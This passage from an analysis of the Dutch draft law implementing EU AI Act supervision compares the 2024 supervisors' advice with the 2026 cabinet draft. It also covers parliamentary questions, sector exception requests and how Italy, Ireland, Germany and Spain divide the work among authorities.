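The first letter, of November 2023, described two options for each Annex III field. The government could appoint the sector supervisor closest to the field, or a broad authority that would draw on the sector supervisors' knowledge. The letter said the country would need a broad authority in any case, because some uses, such as deciding who gets access to public services, do not fall under any one sector supervisor.

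The supervisors then compared the options field by field in workshops. By May 2024 they had concluded that in most fields the sector supervisor was not the obvious choice. An education inspector sees how schools use an AI system, but an AI Act authority must also supervise the company that made it, which may have no other connection with education. The authority must be able to get a faulty system off the market, and it must understand risks to fundamental rights in general, including privacy, equal treatment and legal protection.

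The AP co-wrote the advice that gave it most of the supervisory tasks, which is a reason to read the advice with some caution. However, the council of national inspectorates (Inspectieraad) approved the final text in October 2024, and its members include inspectorates that could have received these tasks instead. Some of them may have been relieved to avoid a large new task without a budget.

The AP and the RDI called the sector supervisors' role indispensable and wanted them to help set priorities for AI supervision. They gave the example of a high-risk system for assessing pupils, used by nearly every secondary school, that turns out to break the Act. The AI authority could restrict its use until the producer fixed it, but schools would suddenly have to assess pupils without it. The education inspectorate would need to be involved so that teaching could continue while the supervisors dealt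 with the risk.

### Where the cabinet departed from the advice

Aerdts wrote in the April letter that the cabinet had "largely" adopted the advice. PRO members in the Tweede Kamer asked which parts it had not adopted, and why.

The cabinet followed the advice on regulated products, critical infrastructure and almost all the other Annex III fields. It also adopted the proposal to keep AI supervision recognisably separate within the AP. The table shows the main differences between the advice and the draft.

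| Subject | Advice of 2024 | Draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the courts | AP, with its exact role still to be explored | Procurator general at the Supreme Court; chair of the Council of State's judicial division |
| Transparency at financial institutions | AFM and DNB | AFM |
| Product cases that cross the boundaries between supervisors | RDI takes the case and gets the power to do so | No such power |
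| Cooperation agreement | Covers sector supervisors, overlapping powers and differences of opinion | Binds only the competent authorities and must cover only the interpretation of terms |
| Sharing information with sector supervisors | Broad basis in the act | Only after a ministerial regulation names the sender and the recipient |
| Regulatory sandbox | One authority leads each project | Every competent authority can admit a developer; no rule on who leads |
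| Dutch input to the European AI Board | Secretariat run by the AP and the RDI, with a basis in the act | No provision for a secretariat |

The European AI Board, in the last row, is the body in which the member states discuss how to apply the Act.

The change for the courts is easy to defend, because the supervisors had not yet worked out how the AP could supervise judges without affecting their independence. The other changes mostly weaken the links between authorities. In their advice, the AP and the RDI described an industrial machine whose AI fails and makes food unsafe. The NLA supervises machines for professional use and the NVWA supervises food, and the supervisors admitted they did not yet know which of the two would be responsible. The AI omnibus has since moved machinery out of the directly applicable rules, but a talking doll with a radio connection raises the same problem for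 the NVWA and the RDI. The advice would have let the RDI take such a case, whereas the draft requires the two authorities to reach an agreement themselves.

Sector supervisors also lose influence. The education inspectorate, for example, is not a competent authority, so the compulsory protocol does not include it, and the draft does not require the AP to make separate working arrangements with it. The AP could therefore end up supervising AI in schools with little help from the inspectors who visit them.

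The AP and the RDI had already proposed how to divide supervision of critical infrastructure. In most cases, the RDI would supervise energy and digital infrastructure, and the ILT would supervise roads and drinking water, with consultation on borderline cases. The ministerial regulation could simply adopt this proposal.

### Do companies benefit from a supervisor they know?

The cabinet's case for a mix of divided and concentrated supervision depends on four claims, one of which is that organisations benefit from keeping a supervisor they already know. This is convincing for a maker of medical devices, because the IGJ already inspects its products and can examine the device and its software together. The banks' association, the NVB, said the basics of the proposed structure were clear and recognisable, and welcomed the use of existing sector supervision.

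The claim is weaker for companies that only make software. Suppose a firm sells different versions of one scoring program to lenders, schools and ambulance services. It may have no sector supervisor, but under the draft the AP could supervise the versions for schools and ambulance services, and the AFM or DNB the version for lenders. If the ambulance version were also a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the IGJ would be involved too. With a single authority, the firm would have one contact and one interpretation of the rules.

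The draft limits this problem by giving most fields to the AP, which Dutch organisations already know from privacy law. A single authority would shift the burden to manufacturers and banks, which would get an additional supervisor for products and services that another body already checks. It is hard to tell which burden would be greater. For regulated products, the AP and the RDI could not say in 2024 how many companies each authority would supervise, partly because the product laws and the AI Act use different terms for the companies involved.

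### Does sector knowledge carry over to AI?

The cabinet also assumes that a supervisor who knows a sector can supervise AI there more effectively. The NVB agrees, because sector supervisors know the context in which a firm uses a system. A financial supervisor, for example, knows how lenders decide on a mortgage and can judge whether a credit score plays a reasonable part in that decision.

The main evidence against the assumption that sector knowledge is enough to supervise AI came from the supervisors' own workshops. An inspector who knows how a school or an employer works does not necessarily know how to examine training data or order a recall.

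The argument for dividing supervision among existing inspectorates is strongest for regulated products. The inspectorates for toys, lifts and medical devices already know their sectors and carry out market surveillance, so they only have to learn about AI. The AP and the RDI still wanted every product supervisor to know enough about AI to judge its effects in its own field, with the RDI providing specialist help.

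There is also a good legal reason to keep AI in financial services with the financial supervisors, the AFM and DNB, whichever of the two gets the larger share. On some points, the AI Act treats a financial institution as compliant if it follows the existing rules of financial supervision. The AP and the RDI concluded that the two sets of rules would fit together well only if the same supervisor applied both. If a separate AI authority checked a bank's internal controls under the AI Act, it would have to judge whether the bank complied with financial law, which is the AFM and DNB's job.

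### Do the remaining fields belong together?

The cabinet prefers to concentrate supervision of fields that do not fit an existing supervisor, so that knowledge builds up in one place and supervision does not fragment.

In their questions in the Tweede Kamer, VVD members wrote that the two considerations in Aerdts's letter described the choice to spread supervision but gave no reason for it. They have a point, because if fragmentation is harmful enough to keep supervision of education, recruitment and policing together, the cabinet should explain why it is acceptable for products, finance and infrastructure. In the letter, Aerdts partly answers this, for example by citing the AI Act's preference for existing supervisors of products and financial institutions. But that preference does not cover critical infrastructure, where the cabinet's only argument is existing expertise.

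The Netherlands already has inspectorates in these fields, for education, work, and justice and security, but according to the supervisors their mandates generally do not cover the companies that make the systems. Independence is also an obstacle for policing and migration, because the inspectorate for justice and security is part of the ministry responsible for the police and could hardly meet the Act's requirement that the supervisor take no instructions.

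The argument for concentrating supervision is strongest for the transparency duties. The AP and the RDI considered dividing supervision of these duties by high-risk field, but rejected this because many of the systems covered are not high-risk and others serve several fields. A program that summarises texts or generates pictures, for instance, does not belong to education or to health care. Dividing supervision would still have required another supervisor for the systems that did not fit any one field.

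A drawback of concentration is that a staff shortage at the AP would weaken supervision in schools, recruitment, benefits and policing at the same time. CDA members asked how the cabinet would ensure that the AP could handle such a broad task on top of its existing work. In a fully divided system, a shortage at one inspectorate would affect only one field, but many more organisations would need AI specialists, who are scarce. Concentration therefore seems the better choice for these fields as long as the AP gets enough money and staff.

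### Can coordination keep the rules uniform?

The cabinet also claims that coordination can make ten authorities apply the Act in the same way. Members of D66, the CDA and JA21 questioned this. Their doubts are reasonable, since the coordinators cannot impose a common interpretation.

The AP handles most Annex III fields itself, which removes much of the risk of inconsistent interpretation. It can treat exam software and recruitment software alike without negotiating with another authority. Courts can also correct an authority that misreads the Act, and the Commission publishes guidelines for all member states. A single authority would not automatically be consistent either, since its education and medical teams could still read the same term differently. But its board could settle the matter within weeks, while ten authorities may have to wait for a court judgment.

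The difference matters most for systems that fall under two authorities. The AP and the RDI wanted the cooperation agreement to cover these cases, for example by having authorities tell each other in good time about planned measures and agree in advance how to handle disagreements. Amending Article 5.1 to require this would be a small change and would need no new authority.

Some supervision would still be divided between the Commission and the Netherlands, however the Dutch organise their own authorities. The NVB asked what happens when a bank turns a general language model into a high-risk system. The Commission supervises the model, whose developer may have signed the European code of practice for such models, while a Dutch authority supervises the bank's system. The NVB could not tell how far a bank may rely on the developer's compliance with the code. Even a single Dutch authority would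 need to cooperate with the Commission to answer that question.

### What members of parliament asked

Members of five parties sent Aerdts written questions about the plan in June 2026. The Tweede Kamer published them without a reply, and the government does not appear to have replied by December. The Act, the draft and the 2024 advice at least partly answer some of the questions.

JA21 asked who takes the lead when powers overlap, and the CDA asked how to prevent gaps where fundamental rights, product safety and sector rules meet. The draft has no general answer to either question. PRO members asked what would prevent paralysis at these boundaries and how often the supervisors would meet. In 2024 the supervisors planned to work through practice cases and to check whether their existing meetings were enough, but the draft does not prescribe regular meetings.

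D66 members asked about the effects on open-source AI, including projects at universities. In their advice, the AP and the RDI warn that the Commission's AI Office can in some cases supervise open-source models only to a limited extent or not at all. National authorities would then have to look more closely at the systems that developers build on such models. A hospital that adapts an open-source model for triage could get more questions from the AP than one that buys a system based on a commercial model, because the AP could not rely on the Commission to have examined the open-source model.

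PRO members feared that lobbying and pressure from the United States could influence the Commission's supervision of the largest models, because AI rules are also a subject of trade and political talks. This is an argument against concentrating supervision in one body that also negotiates for the EU. The Dutch parliament cannot remove this risk through the bill, because the AI Act itself gives the Commission that task. The omnibus has made the concern more pressing by extending the Commission's exclusive competence to many systems that companies build on their own models.

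PRO members also asked who could act against Meta, which they said was scraping photographs of faces on a large scale. The press report they cited was about Meta using its users' photos and posts to train AI, which is different from building the face databases the AI Act's ban is aimed at. Training a text or image generator on users' photos is mainly a matter for privacy law. The Irish data protection authority takes the lead on that because Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the number of AI authorities in the Netherlands would make little difference.

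JA21 members asked whether the Dutch system was equipped to supervise large international providers. The AI Office is responsible for supervising many of these providers' systems, so the Dutch authorities do not have to.

PRO members asked whether the supervisors could accept the plan. Security Management reported that the AP's chair welcomed it. The AFM wants a larger role alongside DNB.

### Every sector wants its own exception

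Business groups generally want uniform rules. In 2024, before the draft existed, the employers' federations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland argued for harmonisation, saying that fragmentation harms companies. They wanted standards that work for both small and large firms, and a continuing dialogue between supervisors and companies, which they said would improve supervision without threatening its independence. They also wanted supervisors to keep their enforcement policy within the law as the courts interpret it. Several authorities could meet these wishes, but they would have to give small firms the same answers.

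The NVB also asked for separate arrangements for recruitment software at banks, the NOvA for lawyers, and the Council for the Judiciary for AI in the courts.

Each request has a reasonable basis, but together they would divide supervision among more authorities. If the government granted the banks' request, hospitals could ask for the IGJ to check their recruitment software, and schools could ask for the education inspectorate. A developer who sells one recruitment program to all of them would then have a different supervisor for each group of customers, although the legal requirements are identical. The strongest reason for an exception is that supervision by the AP could damage something the law specifically protects, such as the independence of judges or the confidentiality between lawyers and clients; a supervisor's familiarity with the sector is a weaker reason.

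### How other member states divide the work

D66 members asked how the Dutch plan compares with choices elsewhere. The table illustrates the range of possible designs with four countries' laws or proposals, as of the dates shown. The German and Spanish texts were then still proposals that their parliaments could change.

| Country | Leading body | Other authorities | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
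| Italy | National cybersecurity agency (ACN), with the digital agency AgID for approving assessors | Financial supervisors for their own sector | Law 132 of September 2025 |
| Ireland | A new national AI office as coordinator | Fifteen competent authorities, mostly existing regulators | Designations of September 2025; outline of a bill from February 2026 |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | Existing product authorities; financial supervisor BaFin | Government bill of February 2026 |
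| Spain | AESIA, an agency created especially for AI | Data protection, judicial, electoral and financial bodies in their own fields | Draft law of March 2025 |

None of the four countries gives all supervision to one body. Even Spain, which set up a special AI agency before the Act was final, planned to leave sensitive fields and finance to other bodies. This is partly because of conditions in the AI Act. The choice is therefore who supervises the remaining fields and how much power the coordinator has.

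The Netherlands differs from the other four countries by giving most of the remaining fields to its privacy supervisor, the AP. Italy chose a cybersecurity agency and Germany its regulator for networks such as energy and telecoms, and both had to consider how such a body could supervise police use of AI. The German bill provides for an independent chamber within that regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, for the most sensitive fields. The AP, by contrast, is independent enough to supervise police use of AI but has to learn product supervision.

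Ireland is closest to a divided model. It designated more authorities than the Netherlands plans to, but it also planned a dedicated office to coordinate them. The Dutch coordinators have large supervisory tasks of their own, so they may be parties to the disagreements they are supposed to help resolve. A separate office would avoid this, but it would be another organisation that needs money and AI specialists.

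Italy and Ireland both designated their authorities in September 2025, about a month after the EU deadline and seven months before the Dutch draft appeared. Italy used a broad AI law, while Ireland designated its authorities by regulation and left the new office for a later bill. The Netherlands might have shortened its delay in a similar way by first passing a short law on the bans, which the AP and the RDI had called the most urgent part.

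The comparison cannot show which supervisory model works best. The high-risk rules do not apply anywhere in the EU until December 2027, so no country has a record of enforcing them. Later results will also be hard to compare, because a country that issues many fines may have strict supervisors, careless companies or a larger market.

D66 members were also concerned about organisations that work across borders. A Dutch company that sells recruitment software in Italy and Germany may have to deal with a privacy supervisor, a cybersecurity agency and a network regulator, each with its own way of working. The AI Act has a procedure that limits these differences. If the AP restricts a system that is also sold in other member states, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. They normally have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody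 objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must also take appropriate action against the system.
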